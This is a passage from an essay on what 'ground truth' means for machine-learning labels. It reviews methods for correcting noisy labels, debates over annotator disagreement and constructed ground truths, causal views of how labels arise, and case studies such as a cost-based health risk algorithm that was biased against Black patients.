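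Relabelling goes further and replaces the suspicious labels. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called CANOLA that combines several of the ideas above. Two networks agree on a subset of probably clean examples, from which the program estimates T. It trains a network through T, as Patrini's group did, until the loss settles. It then blends the network's predictions with the existing labels and repeats the cycle.

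On Clothing1M this reduced the share of wrong labels from 38.3% to 28.5%, while the best competing program reduced it to 32.5%. On a set of news articles labelled by automatically generated rules, the share fell from 44.1% to 16.4%. Some of the older programs increased the number of errors. When a language model had labelled the same articles with 19.0% errors, a program called SiDyP raised the figure to 29.9%. One aerial photograph was correctly labelled "meadow", but the meadow looked like woodland, and all of the competing programs changed the label to "forest". CANOLA also flagged the label at first, but kept it.

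### Right on average

Loss correction recovers the class posterior, which gives the probability of each class among similar inputs. In the example of the 1s and 7s, that was enough to recover each label, because the image was certainly a 1. But if 60% of the patients with a certain kind of film have pneumonia, knowing that percentage exactly does not reveal which patients have it or which recorded labels are wrong.

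Nagaraj and colleagues study what this means for individuals. A developer judges each of a model's predictions right or wrong by comparing it with the recorded label. An example has *regret* 1 if that judgment is mistaken and 0 otherwise. They prove that an example's expected regret equals the probability that its label is wrong, given the input and the recorded label. With two classes and ordinary training, this follows almost immediately, because the developer's judgment is correct exactly when the recorded label is, whatever the model predicted.

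In one example from Nagaraj and colleagues, a disease affects 10% of patients and a test misses a tenth of the cases. On average, only one patient in 100 gets a wrong result, but 91 test negative, and any of them could be the one with the undetected disease. They call this a "lottery of mistakes".

Nagaraj and colleagues changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels in five clinical datasets to negative. They then trained models on the altered labels, with or without Natarajan's correction. On a dataset for predicting mortality, with 40% of the positive labels changed, the correction reduced a simple model's error on the original labels from 33.2% to 19.4%. That is about the same error as with only 5% changed, but regret stayed at 19.5%.

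Regret here is the share of labels that the researchers had altered, which no way of training a model can change, so the unchanged regret is less damning than it sounds. The share of predictions that were wrong but matched the altered labels is more informative. The correction cut it from 17.3% to 5.8%, a large improvement, but about one patient in 17 still had a mistake that nobody would notice. With only 5% of the positives changed, more than half of the patients in every dataset had a label that might be wrong, since any negative could have been a positive.

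Developers can at least identify the most doubtful predictions. Nagaraj and colleagues generate many plausible sets of label errors, correct the labels for each set, retrain the model and count how often its predictions disagree with each patient's corrected label. On one dataset, dropping the most doubtful 20% of the training examples lowered the test error by 14.9% compared with a baseline. The procedure depends on having the right noise model, and it gives each patient a probability of error but does not show whether the label is wrong.

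### Which labels count as clean

To measure success on Y, researchers need a file of true labels, but the labels in any such file are also recorded labels. Nagaraj and colleagues write that they "treat the labels in each dataset as true labels". For Clothing1M, the true labels are those that people have checked by hand. CIFAR-10N consists of new human labels for the CIFAR-10 pictures, and a new label counts as an error if it disagrees with the original. Pickler and colleagues, who use both CIFAR collections, mention that CIFAR and ImageNet are known to contain wrong labels. Hu and Ma nevertheless use ImageNet as the clean counterpart of a dataset from the web.

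This matters less when the researchers introduced the errors themselves. They know which labels they changed, so a method that restores the old ones has undone a known kind of damage, whether or not the old labels were right. Such experiments are good evidence that the mathematics works, though their reference labels are just an earlier version of the same file. With natural errors the scores are harder to interpret, because a method loses points whenever it is right and the "clean" label is wrong. It also gains points for repeating a mistake that both sets of annotators made.

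Many published results also depend on clean labels that a real user would not have. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) points out that most studies report either the best test accuracy at any stage of training or an average over the last few stages. Finding the best stage requires the test labels, so the benchmark also reports test accuracy at the stage that does best on a separate set of noisy labels, a stage anyone could choose in practice.

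Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, applies the noisy-label assumption to the test set as well. Su uses the probabilities of labelling errors and the frequency of each class to estimate a model's accuracy on the true labels, with a range of uncertainty. For example, if 10% of the test labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, a model that is right 95% of the time will agree with 0.95 · 0.9 + 0.05 · 0.1 = 86% of them. Given a score of 86%, the same calculation in reverse gives a true accuracy of 95%.

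That calculation is valid only if the model's mistakes are unrelated to the labelling errors. A pneumonia detector that has learned to repeat every mistake of the labelling program would score 100% on the program's labels but be right 90% of the time. To discover this, a hospital would need a trusted set of labels, such as CT results for a few hundred of the patients.

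## The view that ground truths are made, and can be several

Before a hospital can use CT results as a trusted set, someone has to decide which patients to scan, who will read the scans and whether "possible pneumonia" is its own category. Different decisions would produce different trusted sets, and more than one might be defensible. In *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) therefore argue that a project's ground truth is always one of many that people could have made. They want developers to build several for the same problem and report how a system scores against each.

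Högberg and colleagues give the example of a map of Mars, for which investigators trained a model to sort the surface into 14 types of terrain. It was 74% accurate. The investigators then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes and trained a new model, which was 92% accurate. Högberg and colleagues argue that nobody can tell which labelling is "right" without knowing what it is for. A team choosing a landing site for a rover has to decide whether five types of terrain are enough and how much accuracy it needs.

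Most of the improvement probably came from making the task easier. If each of the 14 classes falls within one of the five broader ones, every prediction that is correct among the 14 is also correct among the five, and confusing two types within the same broad class no longer counts as an error. The error rate fell from 26% to 8%. If the two models were otherwise alike, about 69% of the first model's errors were confusions of this kind. The two labellings are also compatible, just as an animal can be both a spaniel and a dog.

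The second example is a popular dataset from 1981 that lists the physical characteristics of mushrooms and labels each one edible or poisonous, based on an Audubon Society field guide. Its makers labelled mushrooms of unknown edibility "poisonous". That is sensible for people deciding what to eat, but the label now means "poisonous or not known to be safe", and a model that correctly recognises a harmless mushroom can be marked wrong. Nobody can undo this decision from the dataset, because it doesn't record which mushrooms were of unknown edibility.

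Such choices can outlast the reasons for them. In the 1990s the makers of MNIST shrank its handwritten digits from 128 × 128 pixels to 28 × 28 because computers were slow. Classifiers trained on MNIST still cannot read a full-size scan unless someone shrinks it first.

### A ground truth for what catches the eye

*We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) describes in detail how researchers make a ground truth. Jaton spent two years in a European image-processing laboratory and followed three researchers working on *saliency detection*, which means finding the parts of a photograph that attract attention.

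In 1998 the designers of an early saliency program admitted that they could not evaluate it objectively on ordinary photographs, since observers may disagree about what stands out. In 2007 a team led by Tie Liu changed the task to finding the one most salient object in a picture. From 130,099 images, the team kept 20,840 that they judged to contain a single salient object. Three people drew a rectangle around the object in each image, and the team dropped the images whose rectangles had less than 80% of their pixels in common. About 13,000 remained, and nine more people labelled 5,000 of those. The finished dataset showed high agreement partly because the team had removed the images that people disagreed about.

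The three researchers in Jaton's laboratory wanted a program that could handle cluttered pictures, include faces and rank objects by how much they stand out. No existing ground truth covered this, so they made one. They collected 800 images, 632 of them with faces, and paid 30 crowd workers to draw rectangles around whatever caught their attention. They overlaid the rectangles, kept the regions that enough workers had marked, and spent a week tracing the outlines by hand. Their program outperformed all the competing programs on this new ground truth.

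A major conference rejected the paper in June 2014, largely because the researchers had tested their program only on their own ground truth. Jaton thinks that on older ground truths the program would have lost to ones designed for a single object in the centre of the picture. A year later the researchers submitted the same program and dataset to a smaller conference, but presented the dataset as the main contribution. They won the prize for best short paper.

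Jaton concludes that programs built on different ground truths are "irreducibly different and not commensurable". That seems too strong. Saliency is about where people's attention goes, so someone could record eye movements over a random sample of ordinary photographs and see which program predicts them better. The researchers themselves complained that the pictures in the older datasets were unrealistically tidy, so they were judging a ground truth by how well it fit something outside it.

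### What a majority vote throws away

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, treat disagreement between annotators as information, whereas Liu's team treated it as a reason to drop an image. Their annotators read medical sentences and chose the relation each one expressed between two highlighted terms. Everyone agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed "treats". They disagreed about a sentence saying that during the Second World War people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus because antibiotics were scarce. A careful reader can infer from that sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state it.

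Aroyo and Welty keep the full vote counts for each sentence, which record disagreement that a single label would hide. In one sentence, "causes" got ten votes and "part of" got one. In another, "causes" got five, "side effect" four, "manifestation" three, "symptom" two and "associated with" one. "Causes" won both times, so a dataset with one label per sentence would make the two look equally clear. In their experiments, the overall pattern of votes stopped changing at about 15 workers per sentence.

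Aroyo and Welty conclude that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement, but their own results don't require this. One sentence mentioned a physician who was the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts marked the relation as "causes" because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease, while crowd workers read the sentence more literally and marked no relation. Both groups were right, because the experts answered whether haemophilia causes the disease and the crowd answered whether the sentence expressed that relation. Neither answer depends on who gives it. Aroyo and Welty also classify a worker as low quality if the worker keeps disagreeing with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with anyone else, so in practice they don't accept every interpretation.

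*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) makes a more moderate case. Annotators may differ because a question is subjective or has several plausible answers, and Plank argues that ignoring this affects the data, the models and the evaluation. Plank uses the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" could imply that at least one annotator is wrong, as *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) explains.

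Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call their approach *perspectivism* and distinguish two versions. In the weak version, developers collect many opinions but reduce them to one label per item. In the strong version, they keep all the labels for training or testing. As evidence that majority labels can represent people poorly, they cite a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them.

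But a single truth could produce the same figure. Suppose that every image has a correct yes-or-no answer and that each of the 13 experts independently gets 88% of them right. The majority would then be wrong only about three times in 10,000, but each expert would still agree with it only about 88% of the time. So we can't tell from the rate of disagreement whether there are several truths or one truth and some mistakes. Cabitza and colleagues call separating subjectivity from error an open problem.

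### Labelling as measurement

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, approach this problem with tools from survey research and psychology. If a survey asks someone twice how much television they watch, they may answer two hours and then four when the truth is three. Statisticians describe each answer as a true value plus an error. In labelling, the true value belongs to the item and not to the person who answers. For annotator i, item j and occasion t, the model is

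Ỹᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ, with εᵢⱼₜ = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ.

Here μⱼ is the item's true label and εᵢⱼₜ is the error, which has three components: the item's difficulty (βⱼ), the annotator's lasting tendencies (ρᵢ), and momentary noise such as tiredness (σᵢⱼₜ). Chew and colleagues illustrate them with a fact-checking task. A claim that a study proves coffee cures depression could confuse anyone. An annotator without medical knowledge might get a claim about vitamin D wrong every time, and a distracted one might slip on an easy question about Venus. Because tiredness can't literally be added to a category, the sum represents an annotator's tendency to answer correctly, which a standard curve converts into a probability.

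This version has one truth per item. To allow for individual truths, Chew and colleagues replace μⱼ with

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ,

where δᵢⱼ is a stable difference in how annotator i interprets item j. For example, one person may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another may never do so. In the first version of the model at least one of them is wrong, but in the second, both can be right. People can still make mistakes by their own standards, for instance if they consider sarcasm offensive but fail to notice it in "Whatever you say, boss."

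The equations alone do not determine the true label, because μⱼ and βⱼ both depend only on the item and the labels can at most determine their sum. If every annotator calls the coffee claim unverifiable, the claim could be false but hard to judge, or unverifiable and easy to judge. Methods that estimate each annotator's reliability need extra assumptions for the same reason.

### Four annotators and 500 pairs of sentences

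Chew and colleagues tested the model on a dataset from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024). The dataset was made to separate errors from legitimate variation. Its task is *natural language inference*, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs and wrote an explanation for every label. Two months later, each annotator judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations made sense, without knowing who had written it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if its explanation is not valid, and treat different labels with valid explanations as variation.

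Chew and colleagues first assumed a shared truth. They took the label with the most approvals as correct and counted departures from it as errors. The tendency to err varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). The odds of error were also nine times as high for ambiguous items, but this is less informative than it seems, because items counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for them, and departures from the most approved label are most likely on such items.

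The estimate of momentary noise (0.22) is also doubtful. Measuring such noise requires repeated labelling, but the annotators had labelled each pair only once. Chew and colleagues instead treated two definitions of error as two occasions. The second definition also took into account whether the annotator later accepted the explanation, so the 0.22 partly reflects the difference between the definitions rather than tiredness or distraction.

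They then assumed individual truths and counted a label as an error only if the annotator later rejected their own explanation. This reversed the pattern, with a standard deviation of 1.19 between annotators and 0.05 between items. The odds of error were now about a third *lower* for ambiguous items, so annotators tended to stand by their answers even where several labels seemed acceptable, as one would expect if they had stable interpretations of their own. The large differences between annotators are weaker evidence, because someone who rejects many of their own explanations may have been careless in the first round or strict in the second.

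The third analysis used nearly all the judgements, including those of other people's explanations. It estimated how much the chance of approval depends on the item, the labeller, the judge, and the particular pairing of labeller and judge. Chew and colleagues also specified what each account of truth would predict.

| Source of variation | Estimated variance | If truth is shared | If truths are individual |
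|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.94 | much the largest | comparatively small |
| Judge | 1.16 | small | can be large |
| Labeller | 0.02 | small | much larger than item |
| Pairing of labeller and judge | 0.23 | small | much larger than item |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better, but their results don't meet the criterion they set. The variance for items is about four times that for pairings and far above that for labellers. The data don't fit a shared truth either, since judges vary even more than items. But this variation doesn't rule out a shared truth, because a strict judge and a lenient one can agree about the right answer.

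Chew and colleagues rely most on the pairings, because some people consistently accepted each other's reasoning more than others did. The estimate comes from only 16 pairings of four people, and in four of them people were judging their own work. If people favour their own explanations, that alone would produce some of the variance. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that shared habits, training or expertise could also produce it, and they describe their diagnostic as evidence toward human label variation, not proof of it. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that the VariErr annotators differ in how often they use each label. This also suggests lasting differences between people, but these could be differences of interpretation or habitual mistakes.

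A typical explanation had about a 90% chance of approval, so the four annotators accepted most of one another's reasoning. They often considered several labels reasonable for the same pair, which is different from each annotator having their own truth.

### Does "constructed" mean "not objective"?

In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, a short essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Jaton writes that data are never raw, and "consequently actionable truth is never totally objective". That inference needs an argument. People chose the units on a thermometer, and they could have defined fever by a different temperature. But once they have settled on 38 °C, a patient at 39 °C has a fever regardless of what anyone chooses. Similarly, the investigators of Mars chose to have five classes of terrain but did not choose what was on the ground at any given spot, and labelling a mushroom "poisonous"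 did not make it poisonous.

Högberg and colleagues rely on the same distinction. They discuss a catalogue of Martian craters that counted a crater as "fresh" only if there were images from both before and after the impact. They say the catalogue probably labels some "genuinely fresh" impacts as "not fresh", which makes sense only if a crater can be fresh regardless of its label. They also mention a benchmark for cancer immunotherapy, the subject of Jaton (2023), *Groundwork for AI*, that stayed in use despite doubts about its accuracy because the task had no other working benchmark. A researcher in Jaton's laboratory drew the distinction in passing, saying that where the salient thing is in a picture is "a really fuzzy decision", but "You know where the tree ends".

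A constructivist can reply that the thermometer is a misleading example because its rule is complete before anyone applies it, whereas annotators often have to work out what a category covers as they use it. Högberg and colleagues quote a 2021 study by Muller and colleagues that found the meanings of labels in practice were "malleable, changeable, and negotiable". If the guidelines don't specify how many boulders make a boulder field, an annotator who labels a borderline patch of ground is also deciding what "boulder field" means. The reply is right about such cases, but most categories also have clear members, and an annotator who extends a rule can still misread the picture.

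The constructivist could also fall back on the weaker claim that people made each dataset through decisions that could have gone differently. This is true, and it is enough to justify the advice to document those decisions and test systems against several ground truths. But each item could still have a true label once the categories are fixed.

*Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning* (Yang, 2026) goes further than either. It surveys what the main branches of machine learning assume about the "true target", a computational form of the ground truth. Supervised learning and most work with incomplete or inaccurate labels assume that it exists. Recent research on noisy labels and multiple annotators increasingly questions whether the target is clear, definable or unique, but few works deny outright that it exists. The concept generally doesn't apply to unsupervised learning, which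 uses no labels.

Yang posits that no true target exists objectively "as a universally accessible object". The words "universally accessible" weaken the claim considerably, since a tumour that nobody can see still exists. Yang also allows people to adopt the assumption even when a target physically exists, which makes it a policy for working without an authority rather than a discovery about the world. In one application, finding bicycle lanes in street photographs, Yang's team treats itself as inexpert and assumes that the true target does not exist "for us", though the lanes themselves presumably do.

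Whether there can be several truths seems to depend less on how people made the dataset than on whether the target property depends on people's reactions. Toxicity is the strongest case for the constructivist. Whether a comment is offensive depends at least partly on how people take it, and *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) points out that some groups accept phrases that others find offensive. A majority label turns one group's reaction into the answer for everyone, and it is hard to think of a later measurement showing that the minority was wrong to take offence. An annotator can still be wrong about whom a pronoun refers to. Once someone specifies whose reactions count, for example by asking what share of a forum's users would object to a comment, the question has an answer that a survey could get wrong.

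The case for several truths is much weaker when a biopsy can settle the question. Suppose that three of five radiologists call a lung nodule benign, two call it malignant, and a biopsy then finds cancer. The three were wrong, whatever their training or outlook. Keeping all five opinions would still have been worthwhile, even with only one truth, because a majority vote would have discarded the correct answer. The biopsy result also wouldn't resolve every disagreement. If one doctor recommends a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer and another waits for 30%, they may agree completely about the risk but weigh the harms differently.

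Many tasks are between these two, and *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) concedes that the boundary "remains poorly defined". People disagree even about parts of speech. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) studies how readers connect two pieces of text when no word such as "because" links them. Researchers have traced differences on some more subjective tasks to annotators' demographic backgrounds, but they have not done so for this one. Here the differences can come from ambiguous text, unequal background knowledge, vague definitions or plain mistakes. For this paper, researchers examined the cues behind each label to estimate the share of each cause, much as the VariErr annotators judged one another's explanations. For example, an annotator who overlooked the word "not" has made an error, whereas one who thinks that a concert requires an audience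 has a different idea of what "concert" means.

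## The view that learning is about the process that produced the data

An annotator who overlooks the word "not" and an annotator with an unusual idea of concerts can give the same label to a pair of sentences. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how each label came about. The fourth view of ground truth treats a recorded label as evidence about the events that led to it, and holds that a system should learn about those events.

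### Inside the black box

Statisticians disagree about whether to model such events at all. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs x into responses y, and described two cultures of people who study it. One assumes a probabilistic model of what is in the box, for instance that y is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, then estimates the weights from the data and uses them to draw conclusions about nature. The other treats the contents of the box as unknown and looks for any function that predicts y well on new data, such as a neural network. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, but he favoured the second.

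One complaint was that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, which may differ from the natural process that produced the data. Very different mechanisms can fit the same data. Breiman once trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions, which had about the same test error but gave different pictures of the data.

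Breiman still wanted to learn about nature, and thought good prediction was the way to do it. In data on 155 hepatitis patients, logistic regression, a standard statistical model, had an error rate of 17.4% in predicting who would survive, hardly better than the 20.6% from predicting that everyone would survive. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, had an error rate of 12.3% and identified different measurements as important. Breiman trusted the forest's choice of measurements more because it predicted better.

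In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Judea Pearl (2020) concludes that both of Breiman's cultures are descriptive. He had first read Breiman's paper as a dispute between people who study causes and people who only predict, but changed his mind on rereading it. A regression equation summarises how y varies with x, whether or not x influences y. A causal model must also imply what would happen if someone intervened.

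David Cox made a related point in a reply printed with Breiman's paper. People often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as the effect on cancer rates of using 10% fewer medical X-rays, and these are hard to make without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman accepted this point but rejected most of the reply. Cox also doubted that anyone could handle serious measurement errors without a probabilistic model. Breiman thought it "highly unlikely" that more modelling could make error-ridden data accurate, and gave the 1990 US census as an example. After studying thousands of pages of evaluation documents, Breiman had concluded that the proposed adjustments to the count were largely the result of bad data. But reading those documents was also a way of studying the process that produced the data, even though it involved no fitting of equations.

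### Replacing the labellers

The true-label view already separates the true label Y from the recorded label Ỹ and connects them with the noise transition matrix T. In a causal model, the entries of T also describe how people or programs assign labels, a process that somebody could change. If a hospital replaces its labellers, T changes, but the patients' lungs and the films stay the same.

Suppose that 40% of the X-ray films that look like a certain one are labelled "pneumonia". This could be because 60% of these patients have pneumonia and the labellers miss a third of the cases, or because 40% have it and the labellers miss none. The hospital then hires a new team, which misses one case in ten and, like the old team, never labels a film "pneumonia" when the patient doesn't have it. The share of these films labelled "pneumonia" will rise to 0.9 · 60% = 54% if the first explanation is correct,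 and fall to 0.9 · 40% = 36% if the second is.

Both histories imply the same distribution of films and old labels (if there is a true distribution at all), so collecting more of the old data won't help distinguish them. Pearl ranks questions on a "ladder of causation", with association (what goes with what) at the bottom, then intervention (what happens if someone acts), then counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). His general result is that answering a question requires information from the same rung or a higher one.

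Replacing the labellers is an intervention. To predict its effect, the hospital needs either an experiment, such as giving both teams films of patients with known CT results, or assumptions that make an experiment unnecessary. One such assumption is that the replacement changes nothing else. This would be false if radiologists wrote their reports more carefully once they knew people would read them.

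Questions about single labels are often counterfactual. For example, one might ask whether the lymphoma patient's film would have the label "pneumonia" if the program had recognised the radiologist's wording as a negation. It almost certainly would not, and people can tell this because they know the program's rules. Statistics on how often the program is wrong would not be enough to answer the question.

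### Accurate records of the wrong thing

A correctly recorded label can still mislead. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. The program's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but its label was the cost of a patient's care. Ziad Obermeyer explains in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost is an attractive label because it summarises needs efficiently, is available in many datasets and requires no cleaning.

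Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the program's scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, with about 100,000 patient-years of data. The program calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra care, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration.

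The researchers compared the scores with health in the year that followed, using diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. If R is the score and H is a measure of health, an unbiased score should satisfy

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White],

so that a given score implies the same average health in both groups. It did not. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

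Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to unequal access to care, which leads health systems to spend less on Black patients than their health would warrant. Across the sample, Black patients cost 12% more than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540) but had 58% more active chronic illnesses (1.90 against 1.20). Removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

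Methods for correcting noisy labels make no difference here. If the hospital spent $8,000 and the file contains $8,000, the recorded label equals the true one, and a corrected loss is the same as an ordinary one. Someone could instead define Y as health need and treat cost as a noisy record of it. The error would then depend on each patient's access to care, and nobody could work it out from the costs alone. They would need a separate measurement of health, which the researchers had.

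Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, also quotes their suggestion to use a measure of health as the label instead, such as the number of active chronic conditions. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares the two labels using a measure based on how readily a program learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, this measure differed between Black and White patients when the label was total cost, but not detectably when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the racial differences remained significant even with the new label.

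Proxy labels can also make extra information harmful. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses the example of courts that want to know who will commit crimes but have data only on arrests, which depend on both behaviour and policing.

Suppose that police make an arrest for half of all offences in one district and a quarter in another, and that the average defendant in either has committed four offences. Two defendants, one from each district, have two arrests each. The one from the heavily policed district has probably committed about four offences, and the other about eight. If later offending tends to fall halfway between a person's own past and the average, they will commit about four and six more offences, which will lead to about 2 and 1.5 arrests. A model that correctly predicts arrests from past arrests and district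 will therefore rate the first defendant as the higher risk, although the second will probably commit more crimes. A model without the district would wrongly rate them as equal, but it would not reverse their order.

In simulations with a causal model of this kind, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that adding the neighbourhood as an input always improved predictions of arrests, but worsened predictions of behaviour when the neighbourhood had little influence on behaviour. They also proved that extra information generally helps if the recorded label differs from the true one only by independent random noise. So developers need to know how errors in the labels arise before they can decide which inputs to use, even if they only want to predict. Often they can't find out, because the data contain arrests and not offences, and the researchers acknowledge that the decision often depends on assumptions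 nobody can verify.

### Which way the arrow points

Developers often have many more inputs than labels. Whether the unlabelled inputs are useful depends partly on whether the class causes the input or the input causes the class.

An infection clouds a film, so in this case the class causes the input. Let x be a score for cloudiness, and suppose that healthy lungs produce scores around 2 and infected lungs scores around 6, equally often and with the same spread. The distribution of all scores is

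P(x) = P(healthy) · P(x|healthy) + P(infected) · P(x|infected).

If the spread is small, this has two humps with a dip at 4, which anyone can see by plotting a thousand unlabelled films. By Bayes' rule,

P(infected|x) = P(infected) · P(x|infected) / P(x),

and this probability passes one half at exactly 4. The unlabelled films therefore locate the boundary between the classes, and a few reliable labels are enough to show which hump is which.

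In spam filtering, the input causes the class, because a user reads an email and then decides whether it is spam. A user who marks every email with more than three links as spam could raise the limit to five without changing which emails arrive. A million unlabelled emails would show how common links are, but not the user's limit. In 2012, Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues distinguished *causal* learning, which predicts an effect from its cause, from *anticausal* learning, which predicts a cause from its effect, as with the films.

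X-ray datasets involve both directions, because the infection affects the film and the film affects the recorded label. A large collection of films can therefore contain information about who is infected, but not about how the labelling program handles negations.

The argument depends on assumptions that may not hold. The humps may overlap so much that there is no dip, or they may correspond to two makes of scanner. Unlabelled emails could help after all if users happen to draw their lines where few emails lie.

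Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, apply the idea to labelling errors that depend on the input. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations that calculate each variable from its direct causes and an independent random term ε. Theirs has four:

Y = ε₁, Z = ε₂, X = f(Y, Z, ε₃), Ỹ = g(X, Y, ε₄).

One example is a dataset of house numbers from Google Street View. The digit on the house (Y) and conditions such as the font, lighting and camera angle (Z) together produce the photograph (X). The annotator's label (Ỹ) depends on the photograph, so annotators can make more mistakes on blurred ones.

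The method trains a neural network to infer Y and Z from each photograph, and then to reconstruct the photograph from them and predict the recorded label. Yao and colleagues limit Z to 25 numbers, far fewer than a photograph contains, so the network can't store the whole photograph in Z and has to use Y as well. Y then comes to represent the photograph's cluster. Clustering alone would not reveal which cluster is "3" and which is "8", so the method uses co-teaching to find examples whose recorded labels are probably right.

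Yao and colleagues assume that the digit is independent of the conditions, and that nothing outside their model influences both the photograph and the label. The second assumption would probably fail for the lymphoma patient, whose medical history could have affected both the lungs and the wording of the report. They also treat all classes as equally common. The direct arrow from Y to Ỹ is odd, since an annotator who sees only the photograph has no other way to know the digit.

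The table gives test accuracy for the causal method, ordinary training and the best other method tested on each dataset.

| Dataset and type of error | Ordinary training | Best other method | Causal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, 20% artificial errors | 91.5% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| House numbers, 50% artificial errors | 51.0% | 69.0% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% artificial errors | 75.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% |
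| CIFAR-10, 50% artificial errors | 39.4% | 50.4% | 77.4% |
| Clothing1M, real errors | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.2% |

The causal method had a large advantage only when half the labels were wrong and the researchers had created the errors. They generated those errors from the image and the true label, so this part of the causal model was guaranteed to be correct. With real errors, the advantage was just over one percentage point.

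Yao and colleagues also take the results as evidence that the class causes the image in these datasets. That seems plausible for photographs, but the results are weak evidence for it because none of the other methods is the same network with the causal direction reversed. The limit on Z might help in either direction. The fit to the data can't determine the direction either, because P(Y) · P(X|Y) and P(X) · P(Y|X) are the same joint distribution written in two ways. The direction comes from knowing how the data were produced, for example that a house number was put up before it was photographed.

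### Labels that no longer follow the process

Some errors arise after annotation, when developers reduce several opinions to one label. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a model in which each rater has their own error rates. It uses all the votes to estimate how common positive cases are and how often each rater correctly identifies positive and negative cases. It then uses these estimates to calculate the probability that each item is positive.

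For example, suppose three of five dentists see a cavity on an X-ray. Each dentist detects 60% of cavities and wrongly sees one on 20% of X-rays without one. The dentists judge independently, and half of all X-rays show a cavity. The odds of a cavity are then (0.6/0.2)³ · (0.4/0.8)² = 6.75 to 1, a probability of 87%, whereas a majority vote would record only "cavity".

Carpenter (2023), in *Training a classifier with a probabilistic data set*, tested how much this matters in a simulation. Each run began with 32 random weights β and 1,024 training examples. The probability that an example was positive was

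P(Y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x·β)),

where x·β is the weighted sum of the inputs. Carpenter then tried to recover the weights from several kinds of training data. One gave every example its most probable label, which stands in for a majority vote. Another drew each label at random with the correct probability, as the process itself would. The other two used the probabilities directly, either by counting an 87% example as 0.87 of a positive and 0.13 of a negative, or by fitting a linear equation to the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

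| Training data | Squared error in the weights | Average log probability of new outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable label | 15.1 | −0.29 |
| Label drawn at random | 4.9 | −0.26 |
| Both labels, weighted by probability | 2.2 | −0.25 |
| Log odds | 1.2 | −0.25 |

Choosing the most probable label did worst, although it looks more careful than drawing labels at random. The process gives an example with a 60% chance of being positive a positive label 60% of the time. Choosing the most probable label makes that example positive every time, so it becomes indistinguishable from one with a 99% chance. Every example above one half is labeled positive and every example below it negative. A very steep curve fits such data best, and this exaggerates the weights.

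Carpenter concludes that nobody should use majority voting for crowdsourced labels, but the simulation does not support a claim that strong. It had no annotators, and its training data contained the exact probabilities, which real developers never have. Even with random noise added to the log odds, though, the error in the weights was only 1.5. Rounding also harmed the predictions much less than the weights. A log probability of −0.29 corresponds to a typical probability of about 75% for what actually happened, compared with 78% for −0.25. Carpenter did not report how often each model picked the right class. Rounding leaves the boundary at one half where it was, so developers who need only the most likely answer may lose little. Those who need to know how likely it is, such as a dentist deciding whether to drill, have more reason to keep the probabilities.

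### Which part of the process?

The process that produced a set of labeled chest X-rays includes the infections as well as the scanner, the website where the annotators work and how much it pays them. All of these can affect the films or the labels, so the advice that a system should learn about "the process" does not specify which part.

The choice matters because capturing one part of the process can make a system worse at capturing another. Imagine two pneumonia detectors, one that is right about infections and one that is right except where the labelling program makes mistakes, which it repeats. (Whether real models learn to predict their labellers is a separate question.) The second captures more of the process that produced the labels, so if accuracy means capturing that process, the second is more accurate and a hospital would be wrong to prefer the first.

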